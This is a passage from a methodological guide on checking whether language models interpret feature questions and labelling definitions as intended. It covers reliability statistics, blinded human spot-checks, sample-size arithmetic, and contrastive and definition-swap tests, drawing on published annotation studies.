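Both shares come from the answering model, so the score measures how well the question, as that model interprets it, separates the clusters. Suppose a cluster contains five personal accounts of grief, the five texts outside it are factual reports, and the candidate question is "Does the text describe a physical sensation?" Only one of the accounts mentions a physical sensation, chest pain. A model that reads the question as intended answers yes for that account alone, and the question scores 0.2. A model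 that counts any feeling as a physical sensation answers yes for all five accounts, and the question scores 1. The filter would probably discard the question if the model read it correctly and keep it if the model misread it.

Using one model to both write and answer the questions makes this more likely. If GPT-4o-mini uses "physical sensation" loosely when it writes a question, it may well interpret the phrase just as loosely when it answers. The question then meets the system's requirement, because the model answers yes for the texts in the cluster and no for the rest. The problem appears only when a person reads the label and takes "physical" literally.

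The filter can catch some misreadings, especially broad ones. Suppose the math question comes from a cluster of math papers, three of the neighboring texts are chemistry papers, and the other two are about something else. The question scores 1 if the model reads it as intended, but only 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 if the model reads it as asking about quantitative content. With that lower score, it would drop off the list if four other questions scored higher. But the filter can catch a misreading only if the sample includes texts for which the two readings give different answers. If the neighboring texts were philosophy papers without numbers, the question would score 1 under both readings.

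Sun and colleagues found that removing the filter lowered the average score on their similarity tests from 77.6 to 76.0. This is a reason to use the filter to build embeddings that perform well, but a misread question that separates clusters could contribute to the filter's benefit as much as a correctly read one.

The system's other quality figure, the 96% agreement between its small classifiers and GPT-4o-mini, calls for some caution even as a measure of how well the classifiers copy GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini answered no in 88% of the test cases, so a classifier that always answered no would have reached 88% agreement. When the classifiers answered yes, GPT-4o-mini had also answered yes in 74% of cases.

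### What reliability figures are good for

Low reliability does reveal a problem, because answers that change a lot from run to run cannot closely follow any fixed property of the text. Their correlation with any such property is at most the square root of their reliability, by the same reasoning as the correction for attenuation. If the reliability is 0.30, the researcher knows without any reference labels that the correlation with z cannot exceed 0.55. A reliability of 0.92 only limits the correlation to at most 0.96, and in the math example the actual correlation is 0.39.

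Checking reliability first therefore makes sense, as Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They test how much a model's scores vary between versions of the prompt and estimate how much of the variation reflects real differences in quality. They compare a model with people only if it passes this check, and they interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge.

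Zhu disputes this interpretation because the figure also depends on how much the texts differ, and the objection holds for kappa. If a model flips 2% of its answers and its reading of the question applies to 40% of the texts, kappa between runs is 0.92. If its reading applies to only 1%, kappa falls to 0.32, although the model flips answers at the same rate. The low value is still a useful warning about that collection, since about two thirds of the recorded yeses would be flips. The researcher should distrust the entry without concluding that the model is incapable.

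Unstable answers can also help a researcher find ambiguous questions or borderline texts, though with some models they will help little. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open models labeled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, ten times each, at a temperature that allowed their answers to vary. Some models changed their labels more often on texts that human annotators had disagreed about, but four of the seven, including Mistral-7B and both Gemma 3 models, showed no clear difference.

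Rerunning a model on a fixed set of texts is also a good way to notice that the model has changed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the average essay score shifted, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. A researcher who uses the same question list for years could do the same with feature questions, and a sudden change in the answers would suggest that the new model reads a question differently. Deciding which model reads it correctly would still require reference labels.

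## Checking a sample of answers by hand

A person who reads some of the texts can catch a misreading that repeated runs, votes and reliability scores all miss. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a misreading that had produced the main result of Rodrigues's own earlier work. Reading 50 of the outputs behind that result raised doubts about it.

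The experiment used teams of three language-model agents to plan a trip. One wrote the itinerary, one handled bookings, and one gave advice on weather and food. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination, and Rodrigues wanted to know whether this error would spread when the agents could read one another's outputs. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each output by listing which of six true facts about the trip the output contradicted. On average, it listed 28.9% of the facts when the agents exchanged no messages and 55.4% when every output went to the whole team. Rodrigues interpreted this increase of 26.5 percentage points as contamination, meaning that the other agents had picked up the booking agent's error.

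The 50 outputs came from the itinerary and advice agents in teams that shared everything. In 44 of them, the agent reported the wrong destination as the booking agent's claim. In the other 6, the agent seemed to do more than report that claim. An agent that writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona has noticed the mistake without adopting it. The judge counted such outputs along with those that did adopt the mistake.

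Rodrigues meant to ask whether an output asserted something false, but the judge's answers tracked whether a false value appeared anywhere in it. The mismatch probably came from the judge's instructions, which were to count any incompatible statement.

To find out how much this mattered, Rodrigues had three newer judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, label 1,832 saved outputs. For each fact, they judged whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to another source, asserted the correct value or did not address the fact. The table shows the average share of the six facts that received each majority label in the main comparison.

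| Label | No messages | Everything shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Either (any mention) | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

The new judges reproduced most of the original effect when they counted mentions, but it disappeared when they counted only assertions (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). No majority labeled any of the 50 outputs as asserting the wrong destination. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

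The re-score also relies on language models, and nobody has yet compared its labels with a person's. Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for this. All the outputs come from one test system with 13 invented scenarios, and only 10 trials in the main comparison shared everything. In later trials with two Claude models as judges, sharing lowered false assertions by 0.051 if both judges had to agree, but raised them by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough. When Llama models played the agents, 2 of 40 outputs from the other agents asserted the wrong destination. Some errors may therefore spread, but far fewer than the original figure implied.

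### Why the misreading biased the comparison

If harmless reports had been equally common in both conditions, subtracting one rate from the other would have removed them. But an agent can hardly report a teammate's claim that it has never read, so sharing the outputs made such reports much more common. The change in mentions is the change in assertions plus the change in reports:

0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220 (with rounding).

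Rodrigues also calculated how large the effect could get without any agent adopting the error. The itinerary and advice agents wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge read. The wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and the airport. If all of these outputs only reported the error, the rate would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. Such reports actually raised it by 0.204.

Feature questions carry the same risk whenever a researcher compares groups of texts. Suppose math research makes up 10% of the papers in each of two journals, while other quantitative papers make up 10% of one journal and 50% of the other. A model that reads "math research" as "quantitative content" will answer yes for 20% of the first journal and 60% of the second. The researcher then reports a difference of 40 percentage points in math research when there is none, and adding more papers makes the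 wrong result look more certain.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) warns about this kind of error, which depends on other variables in the analysis. This happened with the remote-work labels in Farahat's job advertisements, where the model missed more remote jobs among the better-paid ones.

### Carrying out a spot-check

A spot-check compares the model's answers with *reference labels*, which are a person's answers to the intended question. The researcher should therefore first write down that question in more detail than the feature question gives. For "Is the text about math research?", the researcher might specify that a paper must present new mathematical results, that ordinary chemistry papers do not count, and that a statistics paper counts only if it proves something. If a language model wrote the feature question, a person has to make these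 decisions for the first time.

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, describe a procedure for labelling texts by hand. Three research assistants label the same texts separately, discuss their disagreements and label the texts again. They stop when they agree well enough on their first attempt at a new sample, and then write down the rules they settled on. Across six tasks, giving GPT-4o these rules instead of quickly written definitions raised its agreement with the assistants' labels, measured by kappa, by 0.1 to 0.5. Part of this gain arose because the assistants' labels followed the same refined rules.

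Sometimes the discussion shows that a question has no settled answer. During the human check of *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky tasks, the annotators could not reach a defensible label for four scenarios because the user's request was ambiguous, so the researchers removed them.

Next, the researcher samples texts separately from the model's yes answers and its no answers, shuffles them together and hides the model's answers from the checker. Separate samples are necessary because missed cases and false positives can cancel out in a total. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr label 500 tweets as hateful or not. Zephyr labeled 43.0% of them hateful, which was the correct share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

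Separate sampling also ensures that the checker sees enough yes answers. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people respond to imagined policy risks, a language model put only 10.3% of written responses in the category of interest. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 of these, so the researchers added more of them. Choosing texts by the model's label can inflate agreement with the model, so they also reported results for 100 responses chosen purely at random.

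Suppose a checker reads 25 yes answers and 25 no answers from the imaginary collection of 1,000 texts, in which the model says yes to all 400 quantitative texts and only 100 are math research. Ignoring random flips, a typical result would be:

| Model's answer | Checker says yes | Checker says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (25 texts) | 6 | 19 |
| No (25 texts) | 0 | 25 |

The checker agrees with the model on 31 of the 50 texts, or 62%. This understates the model's accuracy because yes answers make up half of the sample but only 40% of the collection. Weighting the yes and no answers by their shares of the collection gives 0.4 × 6/25 + 0.6 × 25/25, or about 70%.

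The 19 texts in the upper right of the table are more useful than the percentage. The checker compares them and tries to write a question whose correct answer is yes for all of them. If they are papers on chemistry, physics and economics, "Does this contain quantitative content?" is an obvious candidate. If nothing connects them, the errors may be random.

People can easily see patterns in 19 examples that aren't there, so the candidate question needs a test on new texts, where it should predict the model's answers better than the intended question does. Similarly, when Tai and Li (2026) audit codebooks in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, they use one labeled sample to find the faulty definitions and decide what to revise, and a different one to evaluate the revised versions.

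Tables of disagreements have exposed misreadings like this. For *IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search, Gemini 3 Pro rated how relevant songs were to search queries on a scale from 0 to 3. Three annotators checked 385 of the song-query pairs by listening to the songs, without knowing the model's ratings. Agreement was high overall, but the most common error was to give a 1 (tangentially relevant) to a song unrelated to the query. The model apparently applied a looser standard of relevance than the annotators did. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a manual check showed that models often marked a real problem in a text but put it in a neighboring category, for example by calling a contradictory statement incoherent.

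### Why the checker should not see the model's answers

An easy way to check a sample is to show the checker each answer and ask whether it is right. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this approach in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

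The majority chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked without suggestions, but 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the researchers scored its labels against the unaided labels, and 0.79 when they scored the same GPT-4 labels against those from people who had seen its suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what the labels measured. Unaided majorities found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while majorities who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. For "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may have applied a different concept to this label, and that its suggestions moved the human labels toward that concept. A check in which people see the model's suggestions would hide this kind of difference.

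Using several checkers does not solve the problem if they all see the same suggestions. When five people worked unaided, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five, compared with 38% when the screen highlighted the labels in advance. The people had all received the same hint, so the increase does not show that their own judgments agreed more. The suggestions also did not save time.

These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task on which people often disagree, so experts answering a precise question may be harder to sway. But hiding the answers takes almost no effort. The reading that first raised Rodrigues's doubts lacked this protection, because a language-model tool prepared it and Rodrigues then confirmed it. The planned human check is stricter, since the annotator cannot be Rodrigues and cannot use a model.

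The model's answer can still help a checker who has already made a first judgment. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what sentences reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgment. The model had found some examples in large batches that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence complaining that a dish did not look vegetarian.

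### How many answers to read

If a model is wrong on a share r of texts, the chance that n randomly chosen texts contain no error is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a sample without errors. For samples of more than about 20 texts, the bound is close to

3/n.

After 50 texts without an error, the true error rate could still be about 6%. After 300 texts, it could be about 1%.

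The same formula gives the number of texts a checker needs to read to find a given kind of error. If the model is wrong on 2% of texts, a sample needs 149 texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. But a single error looks like a random slip, and the checker needs several to see a pattern. A sample needs 313 texts to have a 95% chance of including at least three errors.

Sampling the yes and no answers separately makes it much easier to catch a model that reads the question too broadly. In the earlier example, 1% of texts are math research and the model answers yes for 5%. It is wrong on 4% of texts, so a random sample of all texts needs 74 of them for a 95% chance of including an error. But four out of five yes answers are wrong, so reading two of them gives a 96% chance.

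Readings that are too narrow are far more expensive to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts have the property, and the model finds 10 of them and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 99% and all its yes answers are right, yet it has missed half of what the question is about. The 10 missed texts are among 990 no answers. By the formula, the checker must read about 296 no answers for a 95% chance of finding even one of them. (The exact number for this small collection is 256, because the checker never draws the same text twice.)

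A checker can look for missed texts more efficiently by reading the "no" answers that are more likely to be wrong. These might be answers for texts that contain related words, texts for which another model answered "yes", or texts whose opaque embeddings are close to those of texts the model marked "yes". The checker can learn from this search that the model misses some texts, but can't estimate how many, because the sample is no longer random.

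Published sample-size formulas are usually designed to estimate overall accuracy precisely. The 385 pairs in the music study come from the standard formula for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers use the verb "consider", recommends a margin of 1 point. With an expected accuracy of 96%, this requires about 1,430 examples from a collection of 50,000 and 1,460 from a collection of 150,000. These sizes are reasonable for estimating accuracy, but in the earlier example, where accuracy was 99%, even a perfect estimate would not reveal that the model had missed half of the relevant texts.

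### Choosing which questions to check

Checking 50 texts per question would take 33,700 labels for all 674 questions from the brain study by Benara and colleagues, and 1,450 for the short list of 29. At 20 seconds per label, that is about 187 hours for the long list and 8 for the short one.

It therefore makes sense to shorten the list first and then check the remaining questions, starting with those whose weights the researcher plans to interpret. But a question may have dropped off the list because the model misread it and its answers predicted poorly, so a researcher who wants to conclude that a property is unimportant should also check the question that was supposed to record it.

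A quick first pass over all 674 questions, reading 10 yes answers for each, takes 6,740 labels. If at least 26% of a question's yes answers are wrong, the sample of 10 has at least a 95% chance of including an error, and the researcher can then check that question more fully. The first pass will miss questions that the model reads too narrowly, because those errors are among the no answers.

Some questions deserve a closer look from the start, including those that use an ordinary word in a special sense, those that differ from another on the list by only a word or two, and those that two models answer differently.

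Checking only suspicious cases would miss the misreadings that models share. *AURA-Eval* deliberately sampled both cases that split its panel of five judges and cases on which the panel was unanimous. On 84 decisions about whether an agent had acted safely, the panel's most common verdict matched the human label 66 times, or 79%. A researcher checking a question list can likewise add some randomly chosen questions to the suspicious ones. Even if 30 random questions are all fine, as many as about 60 of the 674 could still have serious problems.

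The results should be reported separately for each question. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a language model judged whether chatbot responses showed various risk factors for psychological harm. One person checked 2,959 of these yes/no labels across 644 responses and agreed with 92.4% of them. Agreement on individual factors ranged from 83.1% to 98.9%, so the average overstated agreement on some factors and understated it on others. According to the paper, these percentages apply to its targeted sample and not to responses in general. A pooled figure could be even more misleading for a question list, since a few questions may account for much of the error, as they did in Zhu's checklist study.

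### How far human labels protect a conclusion

Labels with a good accuracy figure can still lead a later analysis to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often language-model labels lead to wrong statistical conclusions. The title refers to results that depend on the choice of model or prompt, whether or not the researcher intended this. They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that the full set of human labels supported.

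The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. This rate gives equal weight to false findings and to true differences that the analysis missed or reversed. High label accuracy reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

Baumann and colleagues then tested what a researcher can do with a few human labels. When they discarded the model's labels and analyzed only 100 human ones, they found a difference in about 10% of the cases where none existed. When they put the human labels into the model's data and left the rest unchanged, false differences appeared in 30% to 38% of cases. This is unsurprising, because 100 labels replace only 1% of 10,000 answers. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall error rate fell to about 20%.

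Few false findings with 100 labels are weak evidence that the labels are good, because an analysis of so few texts rarely finds any difference, true or false. In the same study, analyses using random labels produced false findings only about 8% of the time but missed 93% of the true differences. Baumann and colleagues also tested statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference, which uses a checked sample to adjust an estimate from the full data. These corrections reduced false findings but could raise the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

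Their findings also weaken two common excuses for skipping the check. How well people agreed on a task did not predict how often the model's labels led to wrong conclusions, so a question that is easy for people can still cause problems. Models could also produce wrong conclusions after passing the procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which uses a sample of human labels to decide whether a model can stand in for an individual annotator.

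The largest models in the study were from GPT-4o's generation, so error rates may be lower today. Many of the wrong conclusions also involved results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where small changes in the data can reverse the outcome. For tasks with several annotators, Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct, an assumption that a researcher checking feature questions cannot make.

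### When the reference labels are wrong

People also make mistakes, which matter most when the checker is looking for something rare. Suppose the checker in the earlier example reads 296 texts that the model answered "no" for and mislabels 5% of them. About 3 of the texts have the property, but the checker will wrongly say "yes" to about 15 others, so most of the apparent misses would be the checker's errors.

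Rereading the disagreements will catch many of these. But if the checker rereads nothing else, agreement with the model can only go up, since every correction moves a label toward the model's answer, and the checker never rereads the texts that both got wrong. It is fairer to mix in some texts on which they agreed and to keep the model's answers hidden during the second reading as well.

Human labels can be poor. In the study of models that mark problems in texts, the researchers also judged 108 human annotations without knowing who or what had made each one. They accepted only 45.3% as correct, about the same share as for the models' annotations.

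*(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (Overgoor, Knight and Bart, 2025) used human labels as the standard for judging how well language models describe television advertisements. In a later version of the work, *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025), they argue that this standard is noisy. For instance, two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. If a researcher uses one person's labels to estimate how storytelling affects an advertisement's success, random labeling errors shrink the estimate. If the labels have a reliability of 0.6, a true effect of 1.0 would be estimated at about 0.6.

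Many correction methods adjust the model-based estimate to match the one that human labels would give. In this example, they would move the estimate toward 0.6, which is wrong, and checking more advertisements would only bring it closer to that value. In a collection of 10,489 advertisements, the researchers found that uncorrected estimates from model labels were sometimes closer to their best approximation of the true effect than estimates from human labels were. This happened mainly for features on which people disagreed most. The researchers propose having a second person independently label some of the same advertisements to estimate how much of the variation is noise.

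A second checker helps with random mistakes, but not if both checkers misread the question in the same way. Cheng and colleagues describe the problem with a formula. If T is the share of texts on which the model is right and e is the checker's error rate, then for a yes/no question the share on which they agree is

R = (1 − 2e)T + e + J,

where J is the extra agreement that arises when the model and the checker tend to give the same answers, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Suppose the model is right on 70% of texts and the checker on 95%. If their errors are unrelated, J is 0 and they agree on 68% of texts. If every one of the checker's errors falls on a text that the model also gets wrong, J is 0.07 and they agree on 75%. A checker who misreads the question exactly as the model does will agree with it on every text.

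Cheng and colleagues found signs of this when they asked models to classify what people wanted in customer-service conversations. Three assistants had worked out the labeling rules through discussion, and three others received only the written rules. Most of the models agreed more with the second group, even though its members agreed much less with one another (an average kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.61). The first group had probably learned distinctions missing from the written rules. The models and the second group did not know these distinctions, so they made some of the same mistakes.

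The best checker is someone who knows what the question's author meant. An outsider who sees only "Does the text report a protest?" may count labor strikes, just as the model does, and their agreement would hide that the author meant to exclude strikes. An outsider's labels still help show whether the wording is clear.

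## Testing the question with contrastive examples

A spot-check can expose a misreading only if it includes texts for which the intended question and the model's reading of it have different answers, and a random sample may contain none. Suppose a collection consists of mathematics papers and restaurant reviews, and a model takes "Is the text about math research?" to mean "Does it contain mathematical content?" The model will be right about every text, so even checking the whole collection by hand would reveal no errors. Errors would appear when the researcher used the same question on chemistry papers that contain math.

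Many collections contain only a few such texts. If a collection of 1,000 texts has 5 of them, a random sample of 50 has a 77% chance of missing all 5.

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) measured how often three recent models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) gave a text the same label under competing definitions of a concept. One test used the Crowd Counting Consortium's definition of protest, which was tightened between 2021 and 2024. Each model gave the same label under both versions to between 80% and 90% of 3,249 texts, although the researchers had deliberately included borderline cases. For hate speech, they drew the texts at random, and two definitions led to different labels for only 3% to 5% of them on average, because hardly any of the texts counted as hate speech under any definition.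 Competing readings of a feature question about a rare property will often produce matching labels for the same reason.

The texts that did separate the definitions are easy to imagine once described. In one, dozens of nurses picket a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models counted this as a protest under the 2021 definition but not under the 2024 one, which leaves out strikes. In another, about a dozen people stand outside a high school and ask a school board member to resign. ACLED, which requires three participants, counts this as a protest, but the Mass Mobilization dataset, which requires 50, does not. A researcher who knows which two readings to compare can look for texts like these or write them.

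### The math question in a two-by-two grid

Suppose the researcher suspects the model is answering "Does it contain mathematical content?", where mathematical content means visible equations, symbols or calculations. Together, the intended question and this rival question divide all texts into four groups.

| | Math research | Not math research |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematical content** | Typical mathematics paper (both readings: yes) | Chemistry paper full of equations (intended: no; rival: yes) |
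| **No mathematical content** | Mathematics abstract written without symbols (intended: yes; rival: no) | Restaurant review (both readings: no) |

Only the chemistry paper and the abstract without symbols help in choosing between the two readings. Both readings predict the same answer for the typical mathematics paper and for the restaurant review, so adding more texts like these would not help.

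Suppose the model correctly answers the question as it reads it 95% of the time. It would then answer yes to the chemistry paper 5% of the time under the intended reading and 95% of the time under the rival reading. A yes is therefore 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the rival reading, and so is a no to the abstract without symbols. If the two answers are independent, together they favor the rival by 19 × 19 = 361 to 1. A researcher who initially thought the intended reading nine times as likely would now think the rival about 361/9 = 40 times as likely.

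It is easy to overestimate how independent the answers are. Asking about the same chemistry paper twice mostly produces the same answer, and two papers from one laboratory may share an oddity that misleads the model. The strength of the evidence also depends on how consistent the model is. If it is 80% consistent instead of 95%, each telling text shifts the odds by only 4 to 1, and two independent ones shift them by 16 to 1.

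The model might also say yes to both telling texts. Under either reading, one of those answers must be a slip, so the probability of this combination is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%. A third reading, "Is this text from a quantitative field?", gives yes for both, which raises the probability to about 90%. The ratio is again 19 to 1, in favor of the third reading over each of the others. The models that said yes to chemistry papers in the QA-Emb accuracy test could have been responding to the notation or to the field, and abstracts without symbols would help to tell which.

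This calculation compares only readings that someone has thought of. If the researcher had used the chemistry paper alone, a yes would have favored "contains mathematical content" over the intended question by 19 to 1, even if the model was responding to the field. A model can also get both telling texts right and still misread the question. For example, it might say yes to any text containing the word "prove", and nobody would notice until the collection included a report of a criminal trial.

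Wrong answers from a spot-check and neighboring questions on the same list are good sources of rivals. Texts on which models disagree can also suggest rivals. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends reading these texts, instead of additional random ones, to find unclear rules.

### Matched pairs

The chemistry paper and the mathematics abstract differ in subject, vocabulary and probably length, so it is hard to be sure that the equations caused the model's answers. A *contrastive pair*, two closely matched texts to which the intended question has opposite answers, removes most of these differences. For the question about physical sensation, a pair might be "He felt a sharp pain as she spoke" and "He felt a sharp regret as she spoke." Changing one word changes the right answer from yes to no. A model that counts any feeling as a physical sensation answers yes to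 both.

A pair for the math question takes a little more work:

- "We prove that this rate equation has exactly one solution for every starting concentration."
- "We measure how well this rate equation fits the data for every starting concentration."

Both sentences have 14 words and mention the same equation, but only the first describes a mathematical result. Answering yes to both suggests that the model reads the question too broadly, and answering no to both suggests that it reads it too narrowly. If both answers are wrong, the model may have made a one-off mistake, or it may be relying on a cue that happens to give the wrong answer for each sentence.

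A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A model that answers yes to everything gets half of the texts right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed tests of this kind for language systems in general. They worried about systematic gaps in test data. If a dataset's writers have certain habits, both the training and test examples reflect them, and a model can score well with a simple rule that would fail elsewhere. Researchers who knew the tasks well took examples from ten existing tests and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. An original example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*.

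One of the ten tests, BoolQ, asks yes/no questions about short passages. A model that was near the state of the art in 2020 scored 86% on the original examples and 71% on the edited ones. It answered every question correctly in 59% of the contrast sets, a strict criterion because each set had about five edits. On the four tests where the researchers tried the examples themselves, they scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, so the edits did not simply make the tests harder to understand.

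*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts methods from software testing. An *invariance test* edits the input in a way that should not change the answer, such as replacing the city name in a complaint about an airline. A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should shift the answer in a known direction. Testers can also write simple examples from scratch, which helps when a case is rare in the real data or always occurs with something else.

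In one test, a model had to decide whether two questions had the same meaning. It failed on 78% of the pairs that differed by a modifier, such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" Ignoring "physical" in "physical sensation" would be the same kind of mistake. Current models are far better than the ones in these two studies, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest, but the test designs are still useful.

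### Answers that stay and answers that move

Studies of language models as judges have mostly used invariance tests. They check, for example, whether a verdict stays the same when the text is longer or has different formatting. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* adds the other half and defines two rates:

S = share of edits after which the model's answer stays the same, among edits that leave the right answer unchanged;

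R = share of edits after which the model's answer changes, among edits that change the right answer.

The size of an edit does not determine which group it belongs to. Changing "some" to "all" can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewrite may leave it unchanged. The group also depends on the question. Making a text more formal should not change the answer to a question about its claims, but it may change the answer to a question about its tone.

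S and R can take any combination of values, because a model could change its answer at random with one probability after harmless edits and another after meaningful ones. A model that says yes to everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, so even a perfect S places no lower limit on R. A model that changes its answer after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. R is also hard to interpret without S, since a model that answers by coin toss has an R of 0.5.

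The study tested seven models from different companies in four domains but does not report results by domain. The models graded how well scientific sentences matched their evidence, and the researchers applied a cutoff to the grades to decide whether a claim went beyond its evidence. They set each model's cutoff so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. On average, the models kept 94.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed only 31.9% of the verdicts that should have changed (R = 0.319).

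Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, 0.093. Some of the verdict changes were probably due to chance, since about 5.5% of verdicts changed even after harmless edits.

The meaningful edits changed either a claim's scope or its strength. Scope edits made a claim cover more cases, for example by turning a result about one river basin into a result about all basins. Strength edits made a claim more certain or emphatic without changing which cases it covered, for example by deleting "may".

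| Edit | Kind | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring domain | Scope | 0.445 |
| Turn one observation into a general property | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 0.379 |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 0.210 |

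On average, verdicts changed after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven models responded more often to scope edits, though for one model the difference was only 0.003. The researchers had predicted this pattern because deleting a hedge leaves no visible sign of the change. The results for individual edits fit that explanation poorly. Adding an intensifier leaves a visible new word, yet the models responded to it much less often than to the removal of a condition. Removing a condition also changed sentence length more than any other edit, which may have made it easier to detect. The researchers acknowledge that a different grouping of the seven edits explains the results at least as well.

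An R of 0.319 is a reason for caution about feature questions, but it should not be used as an estimate for them, because spotting an overstated scientific claim is harder than answering most feature questions and the models were mostly small, cheap ones. Some models gave such coarse grades that few cutoffs were available, so a model could have detected a change without changing its verdict. The researchers also predict that voting among several answers would raise S without raising R, but they have not yet tested this.

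Even a very low R does not identify the question a model is answering, because the edits in this study compared a claim with its evidence and did not test a particular rival reading. A high S has the same limitation. Harmless edits are most useful when they leave the answer unchanged under the intended reading but change it under a rival one. For example, if a model relies on equations, changing the formatting of a mathematics abstract will not reveal this, but putting the equations into words might.

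### Changing the question instead of the text

A researcher can also keep the text fixed and change the question or its definition. If changing the definition doesn't change the model's answers on texts where it should, the model is probably relying on what it already associates with the concept.

Models sometimes change their answers in response to wording alone. To control for this, Mamaev and colleagues reworded some definitions without changing the rules and compared the effect with that of switching to a different definition. On the protest texts, rewording changed 6% to 12% of the labels, depending on the model, while switching definitions changed 40% to 47%. Switching had the larger effect for all six concepts and all three models. The changes were also mostly in the expected direction. Switching Gemma from the 2021 protest definition to the stricter 2024 one changed 264 labels from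 yes to no and only 10 from no to yes.

This is good evidence that recent models use the definitions they receive, at least in part. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found much less sign of it in older, smaller models. They point out that accuracy cannot show which rule a model is using when several rules lead to the same answer, so they gave each category name the definition of a different category and checked whether Mistral-7B followed the new definition or the original meaning of the name. On the American protest reports, it followed the original meaning for 56% of the texts and the new definition for 11%. On party manifestos, the figures were 30% and 3%.

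They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human labels for the three collections that Halterman and Keith had used. After fine-tuning, the models chose the original category more often in all six combinations of model and collection, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The share of choices that followed the new definition rose reliably in only one combination, by 2 points. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the models which texts the human coders put in each category, but did little to make them follow definitions. Halterman and Keith's results had left this question open.

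The test is artificial, because a reader who saw a march defined under the name "rally" might reasonably assume a typing error. The two protest definitions are a more realistic comparison, since researchers have used both.

Reversing a question completely is less informative, because the answer can be no to both the question and its opposite. A reply that never mentions a drug, for example, neither recommends it nor warns against it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B decide whether replies about health met a criterion. When they reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed for only 17% of the replies from one model and 32% of those from another, but some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct.

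A separate test used 493 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was meant to meet the criterion and the other to violate it. The verdict reversed as expected in 38% of the pairs. Another small model wrote the replies, and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked them.

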